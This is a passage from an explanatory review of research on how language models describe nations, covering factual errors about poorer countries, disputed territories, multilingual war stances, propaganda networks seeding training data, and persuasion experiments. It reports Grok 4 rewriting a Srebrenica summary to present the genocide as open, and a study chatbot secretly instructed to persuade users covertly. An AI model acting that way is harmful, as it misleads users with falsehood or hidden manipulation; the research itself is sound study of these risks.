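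Some statistics are easier to guess for rich countries. Nearly everyone there has electricity, so a model can answer "100%" without having learned that country's figure. But unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions, which can't be guessed this way, were among the statistics that contributed most to the gap. The models sometimes cited the World Bank, but the citation was no sign of accuracy, since the average error in 650 such answers was 0.465.

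Those models are old, but a similar gap exists in current ones. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi et al., 2026) tested eight models on the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly on population and health statistics. In English, the models answered 49% to 50% of the questions correctly for the two rich countries and 20% for Nigeria. The three strongest models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) scored between 66% and 79% on the rich countries but no higher than 29% on Nigeria.

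The researchers also asked every question in Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, to distinguish missing knowledge from weak command of a language. Scores were 9 points lower in Yoruba than in English for Nigeria, and 22 to 24 points lower for the other two countries. Switching language can't lower a score much when a model doesn't know the figure in English. Letting the models answer Yoruba questions in English raised their scores for Nigeria by only 1.9 points. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from gaps in knowledge, though the scores don't show how many led to false answers, because refusals also counted as wrong.

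The test covers less than its 100 questions suggest, because 81 of the Nigerian answers come from one survey report. Some models may have finished training too early to learn from that report, which was published in 2025. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation for the low scores because the models did no better on the 2006 census, but only three questions concern that census. Their larger test of Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries is more convincing, because it draws on statistics from many surveys. The model could name the capitals and presidents, and it correctly answered 98% of questions about politics and 96% of those about culture, but only 26% of those about statistics. Models also do badly on statistics about US counties, so part of the problem is with numbers in general rather than with Africa.

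Results for other kinds of knowledge vary. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that every model it tested was better at checking statements from the Global North than from the Global South. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), models' estimates of public opinion were less accurate for poorer countries and for those with less internet access. On the spatial questions in *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), the gap was less consistent. In one setting, eight of nine models did better on high-income regions, by at most 5.8 percentage points. When the models could retrieve facts from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), four did better on high-income regions and five on low-income ones, with gaps of up to 8.6 points either way.

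None of these errors necessarily reflects a dominant view. A wrong fertility rate for Nigeria is misinformation, but such errors support a stereotype only if they lean in one direction, for example if models make poor countries look poorer than they are. The scores in WorldBench and NaijaFacts show how far off or how often wrong the models are, but not the direction of their errors. Researchers could check the direction using the model answers they already have.

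### Leaving out a rival claim

Misleading selection is harder to measure because every answer omits most facts. Disputed inventions make a good test because each has only a few serious claimants. *Same question, different history* tested 11 models in 12 languages on 21 inventions and discoveries claimed by more than one nation. One is the radio, which Russians credit to Alexander Popov and Italians to Guglielmo Marconi.

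Only 4.6% of the nearly 76,000 answers presented one claimant as the settled inventor without mentioning a rival or the dispute, even though half of the question types were as simple as "Who invented the radio?" Another 60.5% treated the credit as fully open, and the rest named a main inventor but mentioned a rival or the dispute.

The language of the question still affected who appeared in the answer. Popov appeared in 85% of the Russian answers, 37 percentage points more than in other languages. Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, appeared 19 points more often in Chinese answers. Marconi and Alexander Graham Bell appeared in at least 98% of answers in every language. People who ask in English are therefore less likely to hear of Popov than people who ask in Russian are to hear of Marconi.

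This difference is a skew, but most of the answers that produce it aren't misinformation. A short answer can reasonably name only the claimant with the best evidence, and Marconi may appear more often because the evidence for his claim is stronger. An answer misleads if it implies that nobody disputes the credit, as the 4.6% did.

### Disputed land and rival histories

In a border dispute, who controls the territory is usually a matter of fact, while who has a right to it is often contested. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) combined these two questions in *This Land is {Your, My} Land* when they asked models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. They asked in English and in the claimants' languages, 49 in all, and compared the answers with a Wikipedia list of who controls each territory.

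The list gave a single controlling country for 161 of the territories. GPT-4 named that country 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language, and 63.2% of the time when asked in the languages of rival claimants. The researchers divided the difference by the lower figure to get a bias score of about 22%. The score fell to 10% when they told GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper, and rose to 34% when they told it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country.

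When asked about Crimea, GPT-4 answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian. The first answer is defensible as a statement about control and the second as a statement about international law. The Russian answer also included the fact that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian, and the Ukrainian answer described Russia's annexation as illegal. A reader of either answer would learn that Crimea is disputed, but a score based only on the country's name counts them as contradictory.

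A model's answers can depend on its developer's country as well as the language of the question. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), a Korean model favored Korea's position in East Asian disputes even when the questions were in other languages. On multiple-choice questions, the other models did not strongly or consistently favor any country.

Researchers can also mistake a contested claim for a fact. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 17 models scores out of ten for their answers about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and in English. Only two got full marks in both languages, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max got zero in both. Scoring makes sense for questions about who governs Taiwan, but much less for the question of which state it ought to belong to, where a low score may only mean that the model's answer differs from the researchers'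 opinion.

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested how four models choose between national accounts of history. The dataset has 109 events from conflicts among the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union, each with a neutral description and two national viewpoints. The models had to choose the correct viewpoint, or answer that both were misleading or equally correct. On events between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American viewpoint 81% of the time, and GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose it 71% of the time. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick most often called the two viewpoints equally correct. Telling the models to be unbiased made little difference.

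Those percentages come from only 14 events, each tested three times. More seriously, nobody established which viewpoint fits the evidence better. If the American account of an event is more accurate, a model should choose it, and answering "equally correct" would be biased.

Another experiment by Salnikov and colleagues suggests that the models weren't just choosing a favourite country. When the researchers swapped the country names on the two viewpoints, GPT-4o-mini called both viewpoints misleading 43% of the time, up from 0%. The figure rose to 67% for Qwen and 76% for Llama. A model that just preferred the United States would have chosen whichever viewpoint had the American label.

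Treating an established fact as contested is also misleading. International courts have ruled that the killing of about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995 was genocide. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) describes a conversation in which a user asked xAI's Grok 4 to rewrite a summary so that this would look like an open question. Grok 4 complied, calling the killings "the July 1995 events" and mentioning genocide only in a section on interpretations, as one perspective among others. The resulting summary looked balanced but was misinformation, though the user had asked for it and a single conversation can't show how common this is.

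### One war in 112 languages

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests how language affects models' answers on a contested subject, the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with 20 statements in ten pairs, each with a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian statement. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement blames NATO's expansion for much of the full-scale war, and the pro-Ukrainian one blames Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model scored every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 scores.

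Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The resulting balance could range from −100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (entirely pro-Russian). It was negative in every language, including Russian.

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
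| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

He then gave each country the average balance of its official languages and compared the results with three measures of how countries regard the war.

| Measure | Countries | Correlation with balance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a favourable view of Russia (Pew, 2024) | 35 | 0.569 |
| Failure to support Ukraine in six UN votes | 183 | 0.384 |
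| Aid to Ukraine as a share of GDP | 41 | −0.707 |

Where a country's languages produced answers more favourable to Russia, its people tended to like Russia more, and its government tended to vote in Ukraine's favour less often and give it less aid. The correlations barely changed when Chupilkin left out any one pair of statements, and all three models showed the same broad pattern. Many countries share a language, which could exaggerate the correlations, but they became slightly stronger when he merged countries with the same set of languages.

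The figures for rarer languages are less reliable. A model that is weak in a language will probably give some statements middling scores, whichever side the statements favour. If that happened with half of them, a balance of −54 would shrink to −27, about the figure for Sango, without any change in the model's leaning. Chupilkin also used software both to translate the statements and to check the translations, so some translations may be poor.

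The Central African Republic had the least pro-Ukrainian balance of any country, at −38.25. Chupilkin notes that Russian military personnel have supported its army. For its official languages, French and Sango, to average −38.25, French must have scored about −49.2, which is slightly more pro-Ukrainian than the average country (−47.9). The country's rank therefore depends entirely on Sango, which has very little text online. Mali, the Maldives and Laos are also near the least pro-Ukrainian end of the ranking and have official languages with little text online.

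Weak command of a language can't explain the whole pattern. Models have learned from a lot of Russian and Chinese text, yet they were much less pro-Ukrainian in those languages than in Ukrainian. The strongest correlation, with aid, comes from 41 donors, mostly rich countries whose languages are well represented. Strong models can also cope well with rarer languages. In NaijaFacts, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 kept nearly all their knowledge of the United Kingdom and the United States when the questions were in Nigerian languages.

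Chupilkin's checks include leaving out countries that use English, French or Spanish, but not the languages with the least text. Another useful check would be to add statements that nobody disputes, such as "Kyiv is the capital of Ukraine". If agreement with those also moved towards the middle in Sango, poor comprehension would be the more likely explanation.

Even a perfect measurement of the balance wouldn't reveal misinformation because, as Chupilkin points out, the labels "pro-Russian" and "pro-Ukrainian" show which side a statement favours, not whether it is true. Some statements are judgements, such as those about whether Western sanctions are justified. Others, such as those about Russia's main motive for invading, are claims that evidence can support or undermine. A balance of −70 may be more or less accurate than one of −45, and a balance of zero would be neutral only if the two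 sides' statements were equally well supported.

The cause of the differences is also uncertain. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda has spread into training text in many languages, and cites the evidence on Chinese state-coordinated media. But he didn't examine any training text, and ordinary people writing their own views of the war would produce much the same pattern.

### How repetition can imitate consensus

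If 50 newspapers report the same thing, a reader may take this as confirmation, unless all 50 copied it from one press release. Repetition can mislead a language model in the same way, because it learns from passages of text without a count of how many people reached a conclusion independently. One author whose claim appears on a thousand pages can influence the model more than a hundred authors with one page each.

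Developers remove duplicate pages, but not all of them. Li and colleagues searched the FineWeb collections for state media and found 118 million articles, only 58 million of them distinct. The repeats remain because FineWeb removes copies within each crawl of the web but not between crawls. Translated or reworded copies are even harder to catch.

Repeated claims can also reach an answer through web search. A claim usually has to appear on many pages to influence a model in training, and once the model has learned it, deleting those pages has no effect until the developer trains again. With search, a single page can be enough to influence an answer if it ranks highly, but its influence ends when it disappears from the results.

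The best-known suspected attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts in dozens of languages. Few people visit the sites. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The project suggested that the articles might be meant for the programs that collect text for language models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

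In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, separate test of four chatbots, in which only 5% of answers repeated false claims and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was unreliable. These references mostly appeared when the question was so narrow that few reliable outlets had written about it. The researchers concluded that such "data voids" were a better explanation than successful manipulation.

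The two tests agree more than this suggests. NewsGuard's 56 links amount to 12% of its answers, close to the other test's 8%. The tests differ much more on how often chatbots repeated the claims, and the wording of the questions probably explains much of that difference. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, then in a way that assumed it was true, and then as someone who wanted help spreading it. The third wording shows what a propagandist could get from a chatbot, but it is weak evidence of what a curious reader would see.

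Neither test shows that the network has influenced models through their training. A link to a Pravda page shows that the chatbot found it by searching. To test for learning, researchers would have to switch off web search and ask about claims that appeared before the model's training ended.

The network can still do harm under the data-void explanation. Whoever invents a story is at first the only source for it, so every new falsehood begins in a data void and stays there until someone checks it. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day can fill many such voids before fact-checkers reach them.

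Chatbots have also become more willing to answer when good information is scarce. NewsGuard compared ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The share of answers that repeated false claims about the news rose from 18% to 35%, while the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard linked both changes to the spread of web search, since chatbots that once declined to answer would now use whatever the search returned.

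Reliable pages may also be getting scarcer in the text that crawlers collect. Li and colleagues divided state media into outlets whose content the government controls and independent ones such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, probably because publishers had started blocking crawlers. The figures depend on how one classifies outlets such as Voice of America, but the rise was similar under an older classification (33% to 82%).

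These are shares of a very small category in English, where state media of all kinds make up about one page in 500. The proportion is far higher in some other languages, including Uyghur, where state media supplied 17.8% of the pages and controlled outlets supplied more than half of those. Controlled outlets can still report accurately, so these figures don't measure how much is false, but they mean a few governments supply much of what a model can learn or find in Uyghur.

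Web search can correct errors instead of spreading them when good sources exist. Moayeri and colleagues tested a model from Cohere with and without search. Search cut the model's average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and almost eliminated the gap between income groups, which fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The World Bank publishes its figures for every country, so reliable data was available to find. Afolabi and colleagues expect search to help with Nigerian statistics for the same reason. Those figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, a format models seem to learn little from in training. A search tool that could read the tables would find Nigeria's fertility rate. But if only Pravda sites have written about a rumour, search will only return more copies of it.

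## Do readers take up these views, and on what scale?

How much language models change public beliefs about nations depends on how many people read their descriptions of other countries, how often those descriptions are skewed, how much one skewed answer changes a reader's beliefs, and how much of that change lasts.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 million people ask chatbots about Nigeria in a year, and 30% of the answers make it sound more dangerous than it is. Each skewed answer raises the reader's estimate of the danger by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and a quarter of that change remains a year later. Then 30 million people still have estimates that are half a point higher, which averages 0.15 points across everyone who asked. If any one of the real figures is close to zero, the total effect is also close to zero, however large the others are.

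Researchers have mostly studied how often language models give skewed answers, which varies greatly with the task. They have counted chatbot users, but not how many of them ask about foreign countries. They have also measured how much generated text changes people's beliefs, mainly about politics. Researchers don't know how long a changed belief about a nation lasts.

### How many people ask about other countries

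ChatGPT alone had reached about 10% of the world's adults by July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people surveyed had used a chatbot for news in the previous week, up from 7% in 2025, and that only 1% called chatbots their main source of news. The figures come from a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. Most of the growth was in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. Use for news isn't rising in the UK and the US, according to the trade publication Press Gazette.

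The 10% figure includes people who asked only about their own country but leaves out those who asked for a travel plan, help with homework or a story set abroad. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies three-quarters of conversations as practical guidance, seeking information or writing, and any of these could include a description of a country. A separate study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), sorts conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan by topic. It has a category for current affairs, but that would presumably exclude a question about Peruvian food.

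*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) comes closest to counting how often people ask a chatbot about one foreign country. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited thousands of Americans to use it. The war in Iran came up in 0.7% of conversations. At ten conversations a week, the minimum the researchers paid for, an average user would discuss the war about once every 14 weeks. The researchers also cite Anthropic's finding that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, public policy or social issues. Requests about Chinese politics made up a similarly small share of the Chinese-language conversations that Waight and colleagues examined.

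These shares are small, but the total number of conversations is so large that they can still amount to millions. People who never use a chatbot may also read generated text about a country on a website or in a colleague's presentation. Surveys of chatbot use don't count these readers.

### What readers made of hostile articles

Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking Nationality Bias*, studied readers' reactions to generated articles about nations. They took texts about ten countries from the GPT-2 collection used in *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*. Five, including France and Finland, were among the countries GPT-2 portrayed most positively, and five, including Libya and Sierra Leone, were among those it portrayed most negatively. Ten graduate students at Pennsylvania State University each read 120 articles about two countries, half by GPT-2 and half by people, without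 knowing which were which. They rated how each article portrayed the country, from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive).

For the well-portrayed countries, the students gave GPT-2's articles and the human articles similar ratings (3.28 and 3.17). For the badly portrayed ones, GPT-2's articles averaged 2.03. The paper reports an average of 2.97 for the human articles, but the individual ratings in its table average 2.76, so the gap was probably about 0.7 points rather than 0.9. The gap was largest for Sierra Leone (1.36) and Tunisia (1.13). For Afghanistan, the students rated the human articles as low as GPT-2's.

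In interviews afterwards, some students said the articles had confirmed what they already thought, and others had formed an impression of a country they knew little about. One said of an unsourced text, "I would probably just believe it." Another had formed no impression because the texts cited no source. Many noticed bad grammar and sentences that made no point. Such flaws can warn readers, but they are rare in text from today's models.

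The ratings show that readers notice a hostile portrayal, but not whether they adopt it. Venkit and colleagues didn't measure what the students thought of the countries before reading, and each student also read articles written by people about the same country. The interviews therefore can't show how much of any impression came from GPT-2.

The evidence that readers are persuaded is stronger for false claims. Stanford HAI (2024) describes an experiment with six articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns and articles that GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote on the same topics. The claims included one that Saudi Arabia had helped to fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. The Inquirer's *AI propaganda as effective as the real thing* reports that 24.4% of Americans agreed with the claims without reading an article, compared with 47.4% after reading the original propaganda and 43.5% after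 reading GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles raised agreement by about five-sixths as much as the originals did.

A later experiment showed 880 American adults articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from a Russian propaganda site, some published before the site began writing with AI and some after. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports that the two sets were about equally persuasive, although the site published far more articles after it began using AI.

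One generated article can therefore make many readers accept a false claim about a foreign government, at least for a few minutes. But these articles had a single purpose and used claims chosen to mislead, unlike an ordinary chatbot answer about Saudi Arabia.

### Learning a bias without being told it

A story can spread a stereotype without stating it, for example by making a Guatemalan character ill and an American one the doctor. Readers may or may not draw a conclusion from this. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people learn a bias this way.

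In one experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. After each answer, participants saw the answer of an AI system that called about 65% of the sets sad. They could then change their answer, but the researchers were more interested in how participants judged the next set before seeing the AI's answer to it. Participants called 49.9% of sets sad before the AI was introduced, 56.3% while working with it, and 61.4% by the last round.

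People who saw other people's answers instead hardly changed (from 50.6% to 51.5%), partly because the human answers were less biased. The label mattered too, since participants changed their answer 11% of the time when another person disagreed with them and 32% of the time when they believed the same kind of human answer came from an AI.

Another experiment is closer to the stories about nations. The image generator Stable Diffusion drew financial managers as White men 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people of different races and sexes was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% of the time after seeing them for a second and a half at a time. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

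Nothing in the pictures stated that managers are White men, so repeatedly pairing a group with a role was enough to shift participants' answers. A series of stories with Guatemalan patients might have a similar effect. However, participants knew they were looking at AI pictures of financial managers and then answered the same question about managers again, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. They also saw many pictures in one sitting, while a user might read one story with a Guatemalan character in a year. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts.

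### Indian writers and American suggestions

Generated text can also change how people describe their own country. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and a request for leave from work. About half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept with one key.

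The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means the software detected no difference in meaning. Indians' texts moved towards Americans' natural style more than the reverse, though both shifts were small. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the requests for leave, which don't mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

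The content also changed. An Indian who wrote about Diwali without help described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had AI suggestions, described a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which could be almost any festival. Writing about biryani similarly gained "rich flavors and spices" and lost the Malabar recipe and date chutney. Foreigners learn less about India from Indians' writing when it includes such suggestions.

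The shift in style is more convincing than the shift in preferences. Agarwal and colleagues report that sushi was the favourite food in three essays by Indians who wrote with suggestions and in none by Indians who wrote without them, and that Indian celebrities fell from 54% of choices to 44%. With 36 people in one group and 24 in the other, these differences could easily be due to chance. The similarity scores are also less certain than they look, because the significance test treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent when they came from only 118 people.

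Indian participants in the experiment also resisted some suggestions. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, yet most Indians wrote about something else. No Indian participant wrote about the first celebrity it suggested to them. Participants kept their own favourites but accepted the model's phrases for describing them. On average, 53% of the characters in the Indians' texts came from suggestions, compared with 42% in the Americans'.

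### Covert and open persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that people saw the biased material. Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to make its case. Their 3,160 participants, registered voters in three states, first used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

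| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the relevant text, in words | 54 per conversation | 212 |

The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. One reason is that few people saw the message. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did receive the message.

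Repeated exposure made little difference either. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest openings, but their views changed no more. This is some evidence against the idea that small effects add up, though about two conversations in eight weeks are too few to show the effect of many more.

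### Which kind of persuasion does a slanted answer resemble?

A story with a Guatemalan patient is more like the covert condition than the open one, because nationality is a passing detail and the story contains no argument for the reader to accept. On this evidence, one such story should have a very small effect.

Someone who asks "What is Guatemala like?" has already raised the subject, so the chatbot doesn't need an opening and its whole answer is about the country. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this case than either of their main conditions. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. Participants who got the favourable version ended up 0.168 standard deviations more positive than the others. This is about five times the covert effect and just under half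 the open one.

The difference remained three weeks later, at 0.101 standard deviations. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would halve about every four weeks and be almost gone after six months. But two measurements can't show whether it keeps shrinking or levels off.

Even this test differs from an ordinary answer about a country, because the researchers told the chatbot to be one-sided. A chat model's description of Guatemala usually includes both good and bad points. Readers' prior beliefs may matter more. In the main experiment, the chatbot's arguments contradicted what people already thought, whereas a national stereotype repeated by a model will often match what the reader believes. Such an answer is less likely to change a belief, but it could stop the belief from fading or make a vague one firmer. A before-and-after comparison wouldn't reveal this, so researchers would need another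 group that reads a more accurate description, to see how much the first group's views would otherwise have improved.

Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, even though it was told to be subtle. But agreement also makes a slant harder to notice, because users who share a stereotype have less reason to find an answer biased.

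The figures for open persuasion apply when someone, such as a government, sets out to change minds. A foreign chatbot may be about as persuasive as a domestic one. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), Americans changed their views by an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale after talking to a chatbot, and whether the researchers had labelled it American or Chinese made no significant difference. However, the conversations were not about relations between the two countries, and people may be warier of a Chinese chatbot that defends China.

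### The missing experiment

The largest gap in the argument is that nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring people's attitudes to a nation before and after they read an ordinary model-written description or story about it.

A few studies come close to testing whether readers take up a model's views of a nation. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) had a small number of Japanese participants talk with a chatbot that spoke on behalf of Chinese students in Japan. Only two participants reported a changed attitude towards Chinese people in general, and one of them was in the comparison group. The chatbot was also meant to improve relations, so the study can't show the effect of an accidental slant.

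Other researchers have studied easier substitutes for these readers. *Debiasing International Attitudes* (2025) used language models in place of the public to simulate 21 years of American opinion of China. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek and ChatGPT, supports its warning about readers with an experiment on American voters, whose support shifted by 3.9 percentage points after five exchanges with a chatbot. Those voters were choosing between two candidates, which is a poor guide to how people form views of China.

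In *AI's Country-of-Origin Effect*, Manor (2025) leaves the question of how AI influences users' understanding of the world to future research. The University of Fribourg's *The Influence of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Country Reputation* describes a project that includes an online experiment in which people look up a country with a language model and researchers analyse how the answers affect participants' perception of it.

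Such an experiment could be simple. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) asked people to rate their attitude to a political issue from 0 to 100, had them read a generated message or talk with a model, and asked again. Researchers could do the same with Guatemala. They would need to include a group that reads what people normally read about the country, and ask for estimates they can check, such as the share of Guatemalans who live in cities. Otherwise they could show that opinions had changed, but not whether they had become less accurate.

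An experiment would need about 560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.168 standard deviations, and about 13,600 in each group for an effect of 0.034. Measuring attitudes beforehand reduces both numbers, but a study with a hundred participants that found no effect would still be very weak evidence against effects this small.

### When a chatbot is the better source

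Even a skewed chatbot can be better than a reader's usual sources. Glickman and Sharot found that people also learn from an accurate system. When participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, an accurate AI cut their average error from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5. In nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Good answers can probably correct beliefs about countries too.

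People also use chatbots in ways that could widen their view of other countries. Among people who get news from chatbots, 35% use them to bring together stories from different outlets, 33% to translate news into their own language, and 33% to ask whether a source is reliable, according to the Reuters Institute. This last use ranks highly in Turkey and Hong Kong, where the press is less free. A reader in Istanbul who asks for a summary of Greek newspapers may get a fairer picture of Greece than the local press provides. The benefit depends on what the chatbot selects, and readers often don't check. In 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% regularly clicked through to the original reports, so more than half of the users apparently did not.

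Only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, which should limit chatbots' influence. But trust is higher among people who use chatbots (44%) than among those who don't (17%), so the people who see the answers are also more likely to believe them.

Readers who know a country should be better able to reject a bad description of it. One student in the study of GPT-2's articles noticed that the texts about Finland, which discussed national pride and immigration, didn't match what the student knew. ChatGPT use has also grown fastest in low-income countries, so more of the people who ask about those countries may know them firsthand.

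But direct experience gives only limited protection. Visiting the United States made almost no difference to how the students in the national-character research described Americans. The Indian writers knew far more about Diwali than GPT-4o's bland phrases conveyed, but still accepted them. People may also misjudge how much a system affects them. In the moving-dots experiment, participants thought the accurate AI had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. Knowledge probably protects people best against clear factual errors about places they know, and the readers most vulnerable to a stereotype of Guatemala are those who know nothing else about the country.

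### Does generated text make later models worse?

Text that models write can end up on the web, where developers collect it to train new models. If that text is skewed, each generation of models could become more skewed than the last. Agarwal and colleagues raise this worry about text that loses its cultural detail, but they didn't measure the effect.

Some parts of the loop exist. Developers deliberately train models on generated text, as Alibaba did with Qwen 2.5. Glickman and Sharot observed one full cycle of a feedback loop in the laboratory. People called 53% of the sets of faces sad, an image-recognition network trained on their answers called 65% sad, and the people who then worked with that network became more biased. The researchers didn't train a second network on the new answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the bias would keep growing.

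The network exaggerated the bias more when its training examples were less consistent. When the examples were accurate except for a 3-point tilt towards "sad", the network's bias was also 3 points, but when they were random apart from the same tilt, its answer was "sad" every time. Descriptions of a nation's character are probably closer to the inconsistent examples, since people disagree about them and often know little about the nation.

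A simple calculation shows what the size of the feedback depends on. Let *h* be the skew of human-written text about a country, in percentage points away from an accurate account. Let *s* be the share of the training text that models wrote, and let *a* be the skew of a model's output divided by the skew of the text it learned from. If one generation's training text has a skew of *t*, the next generation's has

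(1 − *s*)*h* + *s* × *a* × *t*.

As long as *s* × *a* is less than 1, the skew settles at (1 − *s*)*h* / (1 − *s* × *a*). The table gives the result when human text has a skew of 10 points.

| Share of text that models wrote | Output less skewed than the text (*a* = 0.8) | Equally skewed (*a* = 1) | More skewed (*a* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.9 | 10 | 10.3 |
| 20% | 9.5 | 10 | 11.4 |
| 50% | 8.3 | 10 | 20 |

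If models only reproduce their training text's skew toward dominant views of nations, training later models on their output doesn't increase that skew, however much of the text models write. If post-training makes their output fairer than the web, that output slowly makes later training text fairer too. The skew grows substantially only if models amplify it and also write a large share of later training text.

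The calculation assumes that human writing stays the same, which is doubtful when people accept suggestions for half of what they type. It also ignores that developers can remove generated pages or choose the better ones. For any one country, the most useful missing number is *s*. Public crawls from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 contain little generated text, so researchers could estimate *s* by comparing older and newer pages about the same country. The share could rise fastest in languages such as Hausa, where people have put so little text online that a modest number of generated pages would make up much of the total.

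## What would a fair account of a nation be, and can models give one?

Calling an answer skewed implies that a fairer one exists. There are at least four standards for a fair account of a nation, and an answer that meets one can fail another:

- Accuracy: the factual claims are true, and the selection of facts doesn't mislead.
- Range: the answer presents the views that reasonable people hold.
- Distribution: over many answers, each view appears as often as people in a stated population hold it.
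- Perspective: the answer gives the view of whichever group the user names.

Sorensen and colleagues described the last three in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), under the names Overton, distributional and steerable pluralism. (The Overton window is the range of political opinions that a society considers acceptable.)

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring the range of views in an answer with two fractions. Coverage is the share of reasonable views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of views in the answer that are reasonable. Suppose informed people hold four reasonable views about who should govern Western Sahara, and a model presents two of them plus one that nobody holds. Coverage is 2/4 (50%) and validity is 2/3 (67%). Researchers need both measures because a model could reach full coverage by listing every view, reasonable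 or not.

Both fractions also depend on who writes the list of reasonable views. Diplomats in Rabat would write a different list from Sahrawi refugees in Algeria, so a score means little unless researchers state whose list they used.

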